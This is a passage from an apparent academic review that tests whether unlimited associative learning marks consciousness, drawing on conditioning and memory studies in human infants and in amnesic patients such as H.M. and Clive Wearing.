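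Birch and colleagues reply that if language, imagery and other sophisticated abilities are taken away, the minimal UAL architecture remains and is still sufficient for consciousness. People who have recovered from aphasia, a loss of language, describe experiences they had while they could not use language. People with aphantasia have no voluntary mental imagery but are clearly conscious. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that there is weaker evidence that consciousness doesn't require understanding other minds, but they see no reason to regard this ability as more central than language.

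But each of these patients lost one ability and kept the others, so their cases don't show that experience would survive the loss of all of them at once. The patients also kept a human-sized system for perception, memory and value, so their cases provide little evidence about a system with the same five units that is thousands of times smaller.

How much this matters depends on whether consciousness comes in degrees. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a philosophy blog post, holds that a mental state either feels like something or doesn't, although perceptual awareness can be partial. On that view, gradually simplifying the hallmarks would at some point remove experience altogether, and an animal's learning might not reveal where. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* defends the possibility that experience depends on a core broadcast mechanism which many animals definitely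 share, in which case simplifying everything else would not remove experience. Birch and colleagues suspect that the evolutionary transition to consciousness was gradual. Until someone settles this, a pass by a rat is better evidence of experience than the same pass by a fruit fly, because the rat's version of each hallmark is closer to the human one.

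## Checking the marker in infants: experience before much has been learned

Jablonka and Ginsburg think that newborns are conscious but would fail a test for UAL, because a baby has to build up memories before it can pass. A baby might also fail because it lacks the architecture, or because it has learned something but cannot show it. Babies cannot press a lever on request, and they often cry or fall asleep during an experiment.

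Changing the test can help separate these explanations. Extra training or a reminder should help a baby whose memories fade quickly, and an easier response should help a baby who has learned but can't control its limbs. Neither change should help a baby whose brain lacks the necessary organisation. Researchers who study learning in infants have varied their tests in these ways, though most were not asking about consciousness.

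### Newborns who learn while asleep

Fifer, Byrd and colleagues (2010), in *Newborn infants learn during sleep*, repeatedly played a tone to sleeping newborns and then blew a faint puff of air at one eyelid. NICHD's *Infants Capable of Learning While Asleep*, a summary from the US institute that helped fund the work, reports that after about 20 minutes, 24 of the 26 babies scrunched up their faces at the tone alone. The control group, which received the tones and puffs at unrelated times, had only four babies. None of them learned, but four are too few to show what usually happens to a sleeping baby's eye movements over half an hour.

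Tarullo, Isler and colleagues (2016), in *Neonatal eyelid conditioning during sleep*, repeated the experiment with 21 newborns and a control group of 17, all within three days of birth. The first group got 160 pairings, in which a one-second tone overlapped with a puff in its last tenth of a second, and occasionally heard the tone alone. Electrodes near the eyes recorded a movement on 27% of these tone-only trials in the first fifth of the session and on 75% in the last fifth. The control group went from 25% to 17%. In the first group, 19 of the 21 babies met the researchers' criterion for learning, but so did 2 of the 17 control babies, who had no pairing to learn. A tester who used this criterion on a single baby would therefore have to allow for a false pass rate of roughly 12%.

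This is delay conditioning, which defenders of UAL do not treat as a sign of consciousness, so the babies' success is not a pass.

It is also not a clear case of learning without experience, because the babies spent about two-thirds of the session in active sleep, the newborn form of REM sleep, in which adults have many of their vivid dreams. Tarullo and colleagues found that babies who had learned were more likely to respond to the tone in quiet sleep than in active sleep. If quiet sleep is dreamless, the response may not need experience, but nobody knows whether newborns experience anything in either state, or what those experiences would be like.

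### Waking infants do not always do better

According to *Classical Delay Eyeblink Conditioning in 4- and 5-Month-Old Human Infants*, infants of those ages showed no sign of conditioning in their first session, but did when they came back a week later. Sleeping newborns had shown conditioning within half an hour. The procedures differed, and the older infants were awake and able to look around the room, so the slower result is no reason to think that babies lose part of their architecture by the age of four months.

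Whether infants show learning also depends on small changes in timing. Claflin, Stanton and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Delay Interval on Classical Eyeblink Conditioning in 5-Month-Old Human Infants*, started the tone 250, 650 or 1,250 milliseconds before the puff, with a separate group of infants for each interval. The infants learned only at the two longer intervals, and they timed their blinks to avoid the puff only at 650 milliseconds. Adults typically do best with a shorter interval, so a tester who tuned the procedure to adults could easily conclude that five-month-olds do not learn.

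Trace conditioning matters more for UAL, because it has been one of the defining features since 2020. Jane Herbert, Carol Eckerman and Mark Stanton compared five-month-olds with adults in 2003. In delay conditioning, the infants learned more slowly but eventually reached the same level. In trace conditioning, where half a second of silence separated the tone from the puff, they did worse than adults. An immature hippocampus would explain this, but so might the longer interval that the gap creates between the start of the tone and the puff. Claflin and colleagues found that infants of this age are sensitive to that interval even without a gap.

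The longest gap an infant can bridge is also uncertain. Rovee-Collier (1990) reported that infants had consistently failed to learn when more than two or three seconds separated a signal from an event, or an action from its reward. But *Anticipatory Cortical Activation Precedes Auditory Events in Sleeping Infants* cites work in which three-month-olds learned with a reward delayed by five seconds. In the paper's own experiment, sleeping infants heard a cue, then 3.75 seconds of silence, then another sound, and their cortex became active before the second sound. If they did this without experiencing the cue, that would count against the prediction that learning across a gap requires experience. However, the infants made no visible response, and sleeping infants may experience some sounds.

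Few researchers seem to have followed trace conditioning as infants grow. According to a grant abstract in the Grantome database, it is an excellent candidate for tracking the development of the infant hippocampus, but no one had studied how it changes. In *A new biomarker to examine the role of hippocampal function*, Vieites, Nazareth and colleagues (2015) recommend eyeblink conditioning for a similar purpose, partly because children under five rarely keep still enough for a brain scan while awake.

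Eyeblink tests are also hard to carry out with young children. In *Associative learning via eyeblink conditioning differs by age from infancy to adulthood*, Konrad, Neuhoff and colleagues (2024) started with 200 children aged between one and three and had to exclude 92, including 52 who refused to wear the headband that delivered the air puff and 34 who were too fussy. These children never took the test, so they can't be counted as failing it. The results describe only children who tolerated the headband, and those children may differ from the others in ways besides patience.

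Every age group that Konrad and colleagues tested learned to blink at the tone, but seven- and eight-year-olds learned best, outperforming even the adults. Nobody thinks that children of that age are more conscious than adults, so a better score on this kind of test does not indicate more consciousness.

### A task that suits the baby

Carolyn Rovee-Collier, a psychologist at Rutgers University, tested young babies' memory using kicking, which they do all the time (Rovee-Collier, 1999). She hung a mobile over the cot and tied a ribbon from its hook to the baby's ankle, so that the mobile moved when the baby kicked. The experimenter first counts the baby's kicks while the ribbon is not connected to the mobile, then connects it for training. Days or weeks later, the experimenter disconnects the ribbon again for the test. If the baby kicks more than it did at first, it has recognised the mobile.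 It can't be reacting to the mobile's movement, because its kicks no longer have any effect. Infants of six months and older get a similar task in which they press a lever to move a toy train.

Lancaster University's *Mobile conjugate reinforcement* reports that two-month-olds learn the connection within four to six minutes, and three-month-olds within one. Age makes a bigger difference to how long they remember it. After standard training on two successive days, two-month-olds remember for a day or two, and six-month-olds for about two weeks. Galluccio (2006) found that three-month-olds had forgotten the task after five days, which places them in between. By 12 months, infants can remember the train task for up to eight weeks.

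The training schedule can produce differences as large as these, which look like the growth of a memory store. Two-month-olds normally get two nine-minute sessions. When Rovee-Collier's group divided the same 18 minutes into three sessions, babies of that age remembered for two weeks. A tester who knew only the result from two sessions would have greatly underestimated what a two-month-old can learn.

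The choice of test object can also hide learning. Infants between two and six months old, tested a day after training, kick for the mobile they were trained with but not for a new one. If they were tested only with a new mobile, they would seem to remember nothing, even though they remember the original in detail. Older infants will respond to a new toy train for up to two weeks after training. Rovee-Collier's explanation is that they notice the difference but disregard it to find out whether the new train works the same way.

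Kicking requires little control, and eye movements require even less strength. In *Infants in Control*, Wang, Bolhuis and colleagues (2012) used an eye tracker to let infants of six and eight months make new pictures appear by moving their eyes. The infants began to anticipate the pictures after as few as three trials. Infants of that age could not have shown such rapid learning if they had needed to operate a machine by hand.

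### Infantile amnesia

Adults remember nothing from their first years, which is known as infantile amnesia. This does not show that infants experience little, because a memory can fail at several points. The baby may never have formed it (a failure of encoding), it may have decayed (a failure of storage), or it may still exist but be inaccessible (a failure of retrieval).

Experiments on rats suggest that infantile forgetting is often a failure of retrieval. Richardson's *Infantile amnesia* describes a 1962 study in which rats learned to avoid something unpleasant. Infant rats aged 18 days did as well as adults when tested immediately, so they had learned. Three weeks later they had completely forgotten, whereas adults still remembered perfectly after six weeks. In a later study, 16-day-old rats learned to fear a light that came before an electric shock. After four weeks most of that fear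 had gone, but a single shock the day before the test brought it back. The same shock did not make untrained rats afraid of the light, so it must have revived an old memory.

Reminders also work in human infants. Two-month-olds who had learned to kick to move the mobile showed no memory of it two weeks later unless they had seen it moving the day before. In another experiment, Rovee-Collier's group trained two-month-olds once, then gave them a three-minute reminder every three weeks until they were six months old. The babies still remembered four and a half months after the training, and most still remembered three weeks after that, when they outgrew the task. Babies who got only the reminders showed no retention.

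The timing of a reminder also matters. Galluccio gave three-month-olds one reminder, either immediately after training, three days later, or five days later, when the memory was almost gone. The later the reminder, the longer they remembered. This is hard to explain if forgetting means the memory has disappeared.

None of this proves that every lost memory of infancy still exists. Richardson suggests that forgetting may have two stages, in which a memory becomes inaccessible before it decays completely. When a reminder fails, the memory may have decayed or the reminder may have been a bad one. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these cases by looking for physical traces of the memory. In one study, young rats that no longer froze at a sound they had learned to fear still had raised levels of an activated protein in the amygdala, like rats that remembered.

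Tristan Yates, Nick Turk-Browne and colleagues (2025) used brain scans to measure activity in the hippocampus of awake infants aged 4 to 24 months during learning. According to The Transmitter's *What infant fMRI is revealing about the developing mind*, the infants saw each picture for two seconds, over a moving psychedelic pattern that kept their attention. Later they saw an old picture next to a new one, and the researchers treated looking longer at the old one as a sign of memory. The hippocampus had been more active when the infants first saw pictures they later seemed to remember. This difference was greater in infants over 12 months than in those between 4 and 9 months.

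The hippocampus seems to encode individual events by about the first birthday, so a failure to encode is unlikely to explain why people forget their second year of life. It could still explain why they forget the first few months. The evidence is correlational. A picture that interested a baby might have both produced more hippocampal activity and been easier to recognise, even if the activity did not create the memory. Turk-Browne's group had earlier found that the hippocampus was active at three months while infants learned regular patterns, so the younger infants' weaker result does not mean that their hippocampus was inactive.

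Tests of looking suggest that quick encoding develops later than slow encoding. Behm and colleagues compare two kinds of experiment. In one, babies look at a picture until they lose interest. Three-day-old newborns recognise the picture in these experiments, and some infants still recognise it two weeks later. In the other, babies see the picture for a minute at most. Recognition then appears between six and nine months of age, and experimenters have found it only at delays of two or three minutes. People whose hippocampus was damaged in their first year also fail the short-exposure test after a two-minute delay. An immature memory store could therefore explain why a young infant fails a test that allows only a few trials.

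Infantile amnesia is poor evidence that infants lack experience, because an adult who cannot recall her first birthday may have experienced it, formed a memory of it and later lost access to that memory. But finding a trace of that memory would not prove that she experienced the birthday, because some memories may form without experience.

### How much of UAL infants have shown

The table lists the earliest evidence in these studies for each feature of UAL. "No evidence found" means that none of the studies tested the feature. Behm and colleagues also list the ages at which different kinds of learning appear, but they don't include second-order conditioning or revaluation.

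| Feature of UAL | Earliest evidence | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Novel stimuli | First days of life, with a tone, during sleep | Learning about a new stimulus that is also complex |
| Novel actions | Two months, kicking to move a mobile | A new movement, since babies kick anyway; the eye movement task at six months comes closer |
| Compound stimuli | Two months, telling a familiar mobile from a new one | Responding to a combination when no single part of it predicts the outcome |
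| Learning across a gap | Three months, with a reward five seconds after the action | Agreement between studies, and trace conditioning with complex stimuli |
| Second-order conditioning | No evidence found | Everything |
| Flexible revaluation | No evidence found | Everything |
| All of these in the same infants | No evidence found | Everything |

*A New 3-Day Standardized Eyeblink Conditioning Protocol to Assess Extinction Learning* offers a method for studying extinction from infancy onwards. In extinction, a learned response fades when the puff no longer follows the tone. This would be weak evidence of revaluation, because a baby who slowly stops blinking at the tone may only be learning that it no longer predicts the puff. To show flexible revaluation, the baby would have to change its response because the puff itself had become more or less unpleasant.

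The gaps in the table affect the argument about infants. Defenders of UAL agree that babies would fail the test, but nobody in these studies has observed this, because no baby was given the complete test. Infants tested on parts of it often did better when the task suited them. For now, "infants are conscious but lack UAL" is a plausible prediction about newborns, not yet an established false negative.

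The table is weaker evidence than it seems against the prediction that the features develop together. The ages range from birth to three months, and two features have no age at all, but the ages come from different infants doing different tasks. The earliest age recorded for a feature also depends on whether anyone has found a suitable test. Without the eye tracker, the entry for new actions would look weaker, even though the infants would be the same.

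A proper test would follow the same infants over time. *The Predictive Nature of Individual Differences in Early Associative Learning* reports a study with roughly the right design, which measured delay conditioning in sleeping one-month-olds and compared it with their social behaviour at 5, 9 and 12 months. A test of UAL would instead measure learning across a gap, learning about compounds and second-order conditioning, perhaps every month. If these features form a cluster, an infant who shows one early should also show the others early.

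That pattern alone would not be enough, because a baby who matures quickly will probably develop everything early. Researchers would need to show that the features of UAL predict one another better than they predict delay conditioning or crawling. They would also need to consider the hippocampus, because if it matures slowly and several features depend on it, those features might appear together because they share a memory store. This would support the claim that the features form a cluster, but it would not show that the cluster has anything to do with experience.

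### Signs of experience that do not depend on learning

Until the 1980s, many doctors believed that newborns could not feel pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that they attributed babies' reactions to injury to spinal reflexes, and that surgeons operated on newborns without anaesthesia because they thought a newborn's nervous system was too immature for conscious pain. Many experts have since changed their minds. Newborns respond to painful procedures with changes in behaviour, involuntary bodily changes and activity in the cortex. A 2015 brain imaging study found that some of this activity overlapped with that of adults in pain.

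A spinal reflex can no longer explain all the findings. It can pull a foot away, but it cannot produce a response in the cortex that partly resembles an adult's. That response, rather than the change of opinion, is the evidence, since doctors in 1980 were also confident. It is not proof, because the cortex can process some signals without any experience, and researchers still disagree about when the capacity for pain begins. But it is a reason to think newborns are conscious that does not depend on whether they can learn.

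A tester who relies on learning alone could also miss pain. A newborn who forgets an operation within a day, and who could not have learned to predict it, may still have suffered during it.

Other abilities give some support. Newborns direct their attention to striking things and distinguish their own crying from that of other babies. By four months, infants combine what they hear with the movements of a speaker's lips. These abilities resemble three of the eight UAL hallmarks: selective attention, self/other registration and binding. Testing for them does not require the baby to remember anything the next day. Newborns also prefer their mother's voice, but that depends on learning, because they must have become familiar with it. According to the encyclopedia, no single behaviour is decisive, since perception and action can sometimes occur without awareness, and behavioural evidence should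 be combined with neural evidence.

### When experience begins

Researchers who accept all this evidence still disagree by many months about when consciousness starts. The encyclopedia groups their views as follows.

| View | When consciousness begins | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Early prenatal | Before 24 weeks of pregnancy | The midbrain is already active |
| Late prenatal | At 24 weeks or later | The thalamus becomes connected to the cortex |
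| Natal | At birth | Birth brings arousal and a flood of sensation |
| Early postnatal | Within six months of birth | Neural markers of consciousness mature |
| Late postnatal | After six months | Higher mental abilities develop |

The encyclopedia places both *Consciousness in the cradle*, a 2023 review by Tim Bayne and colleagues, and Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz's 2024 review of perceptual awareness in infants in the early postnatal group. The evidence in the 2023 review included brain networks, attention, and electrical and magnetic brain responses. Hugo Lagercrantz defended the natal view in 2025. That same year, Joel Frohlich and Bayne argued for using clusters of markers so that no conclusion would rest on a single one. Jablonka and Ginsburg's position implies that consciousness begins by birth.

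Much of the disagreement about when consciousness begins comes from theories about adults. Global workspace theory suggests that it begins early, because infants show weak versions of the brain responses that accompany broadcasting in adults. Higher-order theories suggest that it begins late if they require a baby to monitor its own mental states, which probably depends on parts of the brain that mature slowly. On the strictest versions, even a lively eight-month-old might experience nothing, which many people would take as a reason to doubt the theory.

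Recurrent processing theory, according to which conscious perception requires feedback within the brain's sensory areas, also points to a late start. Before six or seven months, masking does not seem to affect infants as it affects adults. Supporters of a late start think the feedback that a mask would disrupt is not there yet. Someone who doubted the theory could conclude instead that young infants see the masked object perfectly well. Either way, the finding is a problem for UAL, because Birch and colleagues hoped to test their central prediction by masking stimuli, which will not work with infants too young for the mask to hide anything.

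### Whether infants can confirm the theory

Jablonka and Ginsburg explain infant consciousness by arguing that newborns have experiences because they have an active UAL architecture, which is sufficient for experience. The argument is valid, but nobody can use its conclusion as evidence that the architecture is sufficient, because the argument already assumes this.

To avoid circular reasoning, a defender of the theory needs evidence of infant experience that does not depend on the theory. The evidence about pain at least partly meets this requirement. Doctors were persuaded by the resemblance between newborns and older patients who can say that something hurts, and that reasoning does not require any view about open-ended learning.

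Some of the neural evidence that infants are conscious is less independent than it looks. The UAL architecture closely resembles a global workspace, so someone who believes infants are conscious because their brains show signs of a workspace already assumes that something very like the UAL architecture is sufficient for consciousness. Her two views are consistent, but her belief about infants should not make her more confident about the architecture. The same evidence might support the architecture for someone who trusts these brain responses only because they match what adults report.

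The premise that newborns have the UAL architecture has some independent support. According to the encyclopedia, several large brain networks associated with adult consciousness are present at birth, though immature. This is encouraging for Jablonka and Ginsburg, but immature networks may not yet work as they do in adults, and these networks are not the same thing as the UAL architecture. Someone would still have to show that a newborn's brain connects perception, memory, value and action in the way UAL requires, and that the connections work while the baby is awake.

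Studies of infants could test the theory if researchers measured the architecture and the signs of experience separately and recorded when each appeared. If the architecture began to work at about four weeks and independent signs of experience appeared then too, this would support the theory, particularly if other skills did not change at the same time. If the signs of experience came months before the architecture, the architecture could not be necessary for experience, although it could still be sufficient. The worst result for the theory would be if the architecture had clearly been working for months in babies who showed no independent sign of experience. Even then, a defender could reply that the signs were too crude to detect what a young baby feels, since babies can't report it.

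## Checking the marker in people with amnesia: experience that is reported but not retained

Amnesia is the strongest human case of consciousness without the learning that UAL requires, because adults with amnesia can report what they experience, whereas a newborn cannot say whether she feels a puff of air on her eyelid. If an examiner asks a patient what she hears while a tone is playing, she says she hears a tone. Her answer is as good as anyone else's, because she doesn't need to remember anything for longer than it takes to give it.

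The timing of the question matters, though, because half an hour later the same patient may say there was no tone. That would be evidence about her memory, not her experience, since she described the tone when it was there.

### H.M., Clive Wearing and children who grew up with amnesia

H.M., a patient who lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, could hold a conversation and could remember a short number for as long as he kept repeating it. In 1968, Brenda Milner, Suzanne Corkin and Hans-Lukas Teuber reported how he described his life: "Every day is alone in itself." He also worried during conversation that he might just have said something wrong, which he couldn't have done without experiencing something at the time.

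H.M.'s reports about pain are less useful. Daum, Channon and Canavan (1989), in *Classical conditioning in patients with severe memory problems*, recount that researchers once tried to condition a change in the electrical resistance of his skin, but gave up because he didn't show the normal response to the electric shock. It would have been wrong to score that session as a failure to learn, because there was no normal response to condition. His surgeon had also removed most of his amygdala, which helps to evaluate threats and rewards. In 1985 Nancy Hebben, Corkin and colleagues found that H.M. did not call even strong heat painful, and that he rated his hunger about the same before and after a meal.

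Clive Wearing, a British musician, developed amnesia in 1985 after a viral infection of the brain. For years he kept a diary in which he wrote, often only minutes apart, that he was now awake for the first time. He then crossed out the earlier entries that said the same thing, denying experiences he had reported as they happened. A researcher who asked him only about the past would have concluded that he had been unconscious all morning, even though he had written in his diary during that time that he was awake.

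In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described a milder condition, now called developmental amnesia. They studied three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged on both sides early in life, in one case at birth. None of the three could reliably say what they had done that day, and they got lost in familiar places. Yet all three attended ordinary schools, learned to read, and knew roughly as much about the world as others their age. *Response to commentaries on our review of Fast Mapping in adults* discusses later data from three people who had such damage before they acquired a vocabulary. They could learn new words, though not necessarily fast. *No evidence that ‘fast-mapping’ benefits novel learning in healthy Older adults* offers an explanation based on two learning systems, in which the hippocampus learns rapidly and other parts of the cortex learn slowly.

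People with developmental amnesia are therefore a weaker example of consciousness without UAL than they first appear. A vocabulary is open-ended, and someone who has acquired one has learned about thousands of novel, compound stimuli. Such a person might fail a one-hour test of UAL but pass one that lasted a year.

Patients who become amnesic as adults usually learn fewer new facts. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes H.M.'s factual learning as "clearly impaired" and criticises researchers who took the little that such patients do learn as proof that factual knowledge doesn't need the hippocampus. One team suggested that a patient's factual learning might be fully preserved, but its experiments had no control group. If a test of the marker needs conscious people who learn as few new facts as possible, the best subjects are adults with extensive damage to both temporal lobes.

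### What Clark and Squire found in 1998

The most influential study of conditioning in people with amnesia is Robert Clark and Larry Squire's *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (1998). Squire presents conscious awareness as the key difference between declarative and non-declarative memory in his autobiographical chapter, *Larry R. Squire* (2020). In the 1998 study, he and Clark asked whether that difference could explain why trace conditioning needs the hippocampus and delay conditioning does not.

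They tested four severely amnesic patients and 48 healthy volunteers. Each participant watched a silent film while two sounds, a tone and a burst of white noise, played at intervals. One sound predicted a puff of air to the eye and the other never did. The score was the percentage of predictive sounds that produced an anticipatory blink, minus the percentage for the other sound. Someone who blinked at 60% of the predictive sounds and 20% of the others would score 40, and someone who blinked at every sound would score zero.

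The study used two delay tasks and two trace tasks. In the delay tasks, the sound continued until the puff ended. In the trace tasks, it stopped either half a second or a full second before the puff began. In the longer version of each task, the puff came 1.25 seconds after the sound started, so a difference in results between these versions could not be due to a longer wait. The comparison of trace and delay conditioning in infants lacked this control.

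Afterwards the participants answered true-or-false questions about the film and about how the sounds and the puff were related. Clark and Squire counted participants as aware if they correctly answered at least 13 of the 17 questions about that relationship. Someone guessing would reach that score about 2.5% of the time.

The patients learned both delay tasks at a normal rate but neither trace task. None of them showed awareness on the questionnaire. Among the healthy volunteers, awareness made no difference to delay conditioning, but only the aware volunteers learned the trace tasks. Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning depends on the hippocampus because a person has to acquire conscious knowledge of the relationship during the session. They also suggested that trace conditioning might be a way to study awareness in other animals.

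The groups were small. Clark's lecture slides, *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*, plot four patients beside seven aware volunteers and either three or seven unaware ones, over 120 trials. One person behaving oddly can change a group's average considerably. Also, people who paid more attention to the sounds might have both noticed the relationship and learned to blink, without the noticing causing the learning.

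Clark and Squire addressed this in a follow-up, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, by manipulating awareness. They explained the relationship between the stimuli to some volunteers beforehand and gave others a demanding second task to keep them from noticing it. The explanation helped with trace conditioning, and the second task prevented trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* used the same procedure but found that healthy people needed awareness for both.

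Another experiment on Clark's slides separates expectation from habit. After several puffs in a row, people expect the next sound to come without a puff (the gambler's fallacy). In delay conditioning, volunteers blinked more after such a run, even though they expected a puff less. In trace conditioning, they blinked more when they expected a puff more. If this is right, the amnesic patients fail trace conditioning because they can't hold an expectation from one trial to the next.

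The "awareness" in all these experiments is contingency awareness. The four patients lacked it, but they were awake, watching a film, and able to say that they had just felt a puff of air. The best-known evidence linking trace conditioning to consciousness therefore includes four conscious people who could not learn this way.

### Why half a second is too long

In 1997, Regina McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues tested amnesic patients with gaps of 500, 750 and 1,000 milliseconds. The patients produced fewer anticipatory blinks than the controls.

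The patients' failure at trace conditioning is puzzling because people with amnesia can usually repeat a string of digits after several seconds, so the tone can't simply have vanished from their minds within half a second. Jablonka and Ginsburg treat trace conditioning as a sign that an animal can hold compound patterns in working memory and integrate information over time. That may be a good inference when an animal passes, but a failure doesn't support the conclusion that the animal lacks these abilities, since the patients have working memory and still fail.

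Perhaps working memory holds the tone, but the hippocampus has to time the response. Franklin and Grossberg model the hippocampus as sustaining attention to an important event for as long as the task requires, and they cite hippocampal "time cells" as support. They also review evidence that hippocampal damage disrupts trace conditioning that an animal learned recently but spares what it learned long before. So the hippocampus seems to be needed to learn the response but not to produce it. A rabbit that had mastered trace conditioning two months before its injury could still pass a test of that learning, but fail to learn anything similar again.

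### More than a thousand trials

In 2005, Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire studied how much two of the most severely amnesic patients, E.P. and G.P., could learn with enough time. Viral encephalitis had destroyed most of their medial temporal lobes, and they had no detectable declarative memory for anything new.

The task used eight pairs of ordinary objects, and one object in each pair was always correct. On each trial, the patient saw one pair and chose an object. Patients did 40 trials per session, about twice a week. Healthy volunteers learned all the pairs within a few sessions. E.P. took 36 sessions (1,440 trials) and G.P. took 28 (1,120 trials), but both ended up choosing correctly most of the time. At the start of each session, neither could describe the task or the objects. When E.P. was doing well, the researchers asked him how he chose, and he said that "the hand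 goes for it".

The patients' learning was rigid. When the researchers put all 16 objects on the table together and asked for the correct ones, healthy volunteers had no trouble, but the patients' performance fell sharply. It recovered when the researchers presented the objects in their usual pairs again.

If E.P. had taken a test of 200 trials, he would have appeared unable to learn the pairs. More training raised his score, but he was still learning in the same way. UAL requires learning that a creature can revise and build on, and E.P. could not even use what he had learned when the objects were arranged differently. A tester who sets no limit on trials therefore also has to check whether the learner can use what it has learned in a new way.

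### Calling a task implicit because patients can do it

Psychologists often call this kind of learning implicit, meaning that it happens without awareness. Sometimes their only reason is that amnesic patients can do it. This reasoning is circular because they assume that amnesia destroys conscious memory, classify whatever the patients still learn as unconscious, and then cite the patients as evidence that unconscious learning survives amnesia. No result could count against the claim, because even if a patient learned a new task consciously, these psychologists would classify the task as implicit.

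Rickard and Grafman (1998) list "declarative versus procedural" and "explicit versus implicit" among the several dichotomies that researchers have proposed to distinguish what amnesic patients lose from what they keep. Neither dichotomy explains the pattern by itself. *A neurobiology of learning beyond the declarative non-declarative distinction* criticises the literature for treating learning about episodes as declarative by definition. It proposes instead that hippocampal patients have lost the ability to learn unique combinations of stimuli. For example, they find it harder to recognise which two items appeared together than to recognise the items themselves. This account describes the deficit without mentioning consciousness, so it leaves open whether a given piece of learning was conscious.

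To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to measure awareness separately from memory. Clark and Squire did this with their healthy volunteers, whose answers could have been unrelated to trace conditioning. The patients' answers are less informative because the questionnaire came at the end of the session. A patient might have noticed that the tone came before the puff, then forgotten it before anyone asked. To find out, researchers would have to ask during the session, right after a puff.

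Miller, Kennard and colleagues (2024), in *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning*, use the word "implicit" more carefully. They call the learning of visible sequences implicit only in the sense that nobody told participants there was a regularity, so some participants may have noticed it for themselves.

### Whether damage to one feature affects the others

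Birch and colleagues give a weaker and a stronger version of their prediction about brain damage. In the weaker version, an injury that impairs one element should also affect "some of the other elements". In the stronger version, it should impair all the others to some extent. A patient who lost trace conditioning and reversal learning but kept second-order conditioning intact would fit the weaker version but refute the stronger one.

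Daum and colleagues tested three patients with temporal lobe damage on reversal learning and on learning about combinations. In the combination task, a red or green light shone for six seconds, and a tone sounded a second after it went off. A puff of air came with the tone after one colour but not the other. All three patients began to blink at the tone by the fifth trial, whereas healthy volunteers in an earlier study had taken five to ten trials on average. But none of the patients learned to blink more after the colour that predicted a puff. One of them correctly stated the rule when the experimenters interviewed him, so he had the contingency awareness that Clark and Squire's patients lacked. Yet he blinked on 42% of the trials with the colour that predicted a puff and on 67% of the others.

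The result is hard to interpret. The patients had to use a combination of light and tone, but the light ended a second before the tone began, and that gap alone might explain why they failed to learn. They had only 30 to 36 trials, and the study had no control group of its own. The experimenters then swapped the colours to test reversal, but they acknowledged that this couldn't test reversal in patients who hadn't learned the original association.

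Maria Carrillo and colleagues avoided this last problem in 2001 by using an easier discrimination. Patients with temporal lobe amnesia learned which of two signals predicted the puff, but did worse than controls when the other signal began to predict it instead. This is better evidence that hippocampal damage impairs reversal, and it fits the prediction.

*Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* provides the most direct evidence on compound stimuli. The researchers tested patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, who had to learn what a combination of features predicted. The patients did badly whether or not the combination involved places. The researchers also analysed people's strategies, because a patient can get some answers right by learning about single features without combining them.

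Miller and colleagues found a less uniform pattern in nine men with damage to CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus. The men watched a repeating sequence of symbols that they could predict only by combining the two previous events. Five minutes later, they could recognise the sequence if the symbols had appeared in four different places, but not if they had all appeared in the same place. They recognised new single symbols well, but did no better than chance at recognising a symbol in a different place. So damage to the hippocampus doesn't abolish all learning about complex stimuli, though the undamaged parts of the men's hippocampi may have been enough for the sequence they recognised.

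None of these patient studies tested second-order conditioning, but Asaf Gilboa and colleagues found in 2014 that hippocampal damage in rats impaired second-order conditioning and spared first-order conditioning, as the prediction implies. Outcome devaluation may be an exception, because Laura Corbit and Bernard Balleine reported in 2000 that rats with hippocampal damage still worked less for a food once they had eaten their fill of it, as healthy rats do.

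| Feature | With hippocampal damage | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | Patients fail or do poorly with gaps of half a second to a second | Small groups |
| Compound stimuli | Patients do poorly on combinations of features, but can recognise some complex sequences | The damage differs between studies |
| Novel stimuli | Patients can recognise new single items and learn new signals in delay conditioning | This requires much less than learning about a new compound |
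| Reversal | Patients do poorly even after learning the original discrimination | Reversal may simply be harder |
| Second-order conditioning | Rats do poorly | Needs a matching test in patients |
| Outcome devaluation | Rats do normally | Needs a matching test in patients |

The evidence supports the weaker version of the prediction fairly well. If the devaluation result in rats also holds for people, it is some evidence against the stronger version.

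Even the successes may have little to do with UAL. Healthy adults often solve these tasks by working out a rule and remembering it, and amnesic patients can't remember the rule. That alone could impair trace conditioning, reversal and learning about combinations. If so, the features would decline together in human patients because of how adults approach the tasks, and might not do so in a bee. A fairer test would give patients and controls tasks that neither group solves by working out a rule.

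### When the architecture itself is damaged

Hippocampal damage removes part of the memory unit in the UAL architecture. Defenders of UAL therefore can't explain failure in people with amnesia as they explain it in newborns, by saying that the architecture is complete and only the memories are missing.

One reply is that the patient still has the rest of the memory unit. She knows what a cup is for, so memory still informs what she sees. But people can lose more than the ability to store new memories and still be conscious. Miller and colleagues' patients could not store new events normally and had also lost many memories of their own lives, going back about 50 years before the damage. Yet the experiment required them to watch the screen and keep a running count of the symbols in bold type.

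Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, use the anatomy of fish to support the suggestion that one structure served as both memory unit and central hub in early vertebrates. In fish, the region corresponding to the hippocampus receives information from all the senses and from the systems for value, and most of the output that guides behaviour passes through it. As mammals evolved, the neocortex took over more of the integration and the hippocampus specialised in storing events quickly. If so, hippocampal damage removes a person's memory store but leaves the hub intact, which could help explain how people with amnesia report experiences they don't retain.

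The evidence for this account comes from comparing the anatomy of brains, so it wasn't invented just to deal with amnesia. A fish that lost the same region would also lose the hub, and on this account it might lose its experiences. So human patients remaining conscious is no reason to think that a fish with similar damage would.

The account is also hard to reconcile with Zacks and Jablonka's claim that consciousness is a property of the whole system and requires interaction between the sensory, value, memory and motor units. If they mean this strictly, serious damage to any unit should affect experience, and there is some evidence that it does. Demis Hassabis and colleagues found in 2007 that patients with hippocampal damage described imagined scenes as fragments rather than coherent places. Wearing's conviction that he had only just woken up may also have been a change in his experience,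 not merely a false belief. But although the damage seems to have changed what these patients experienced, they plainly still had experiences.

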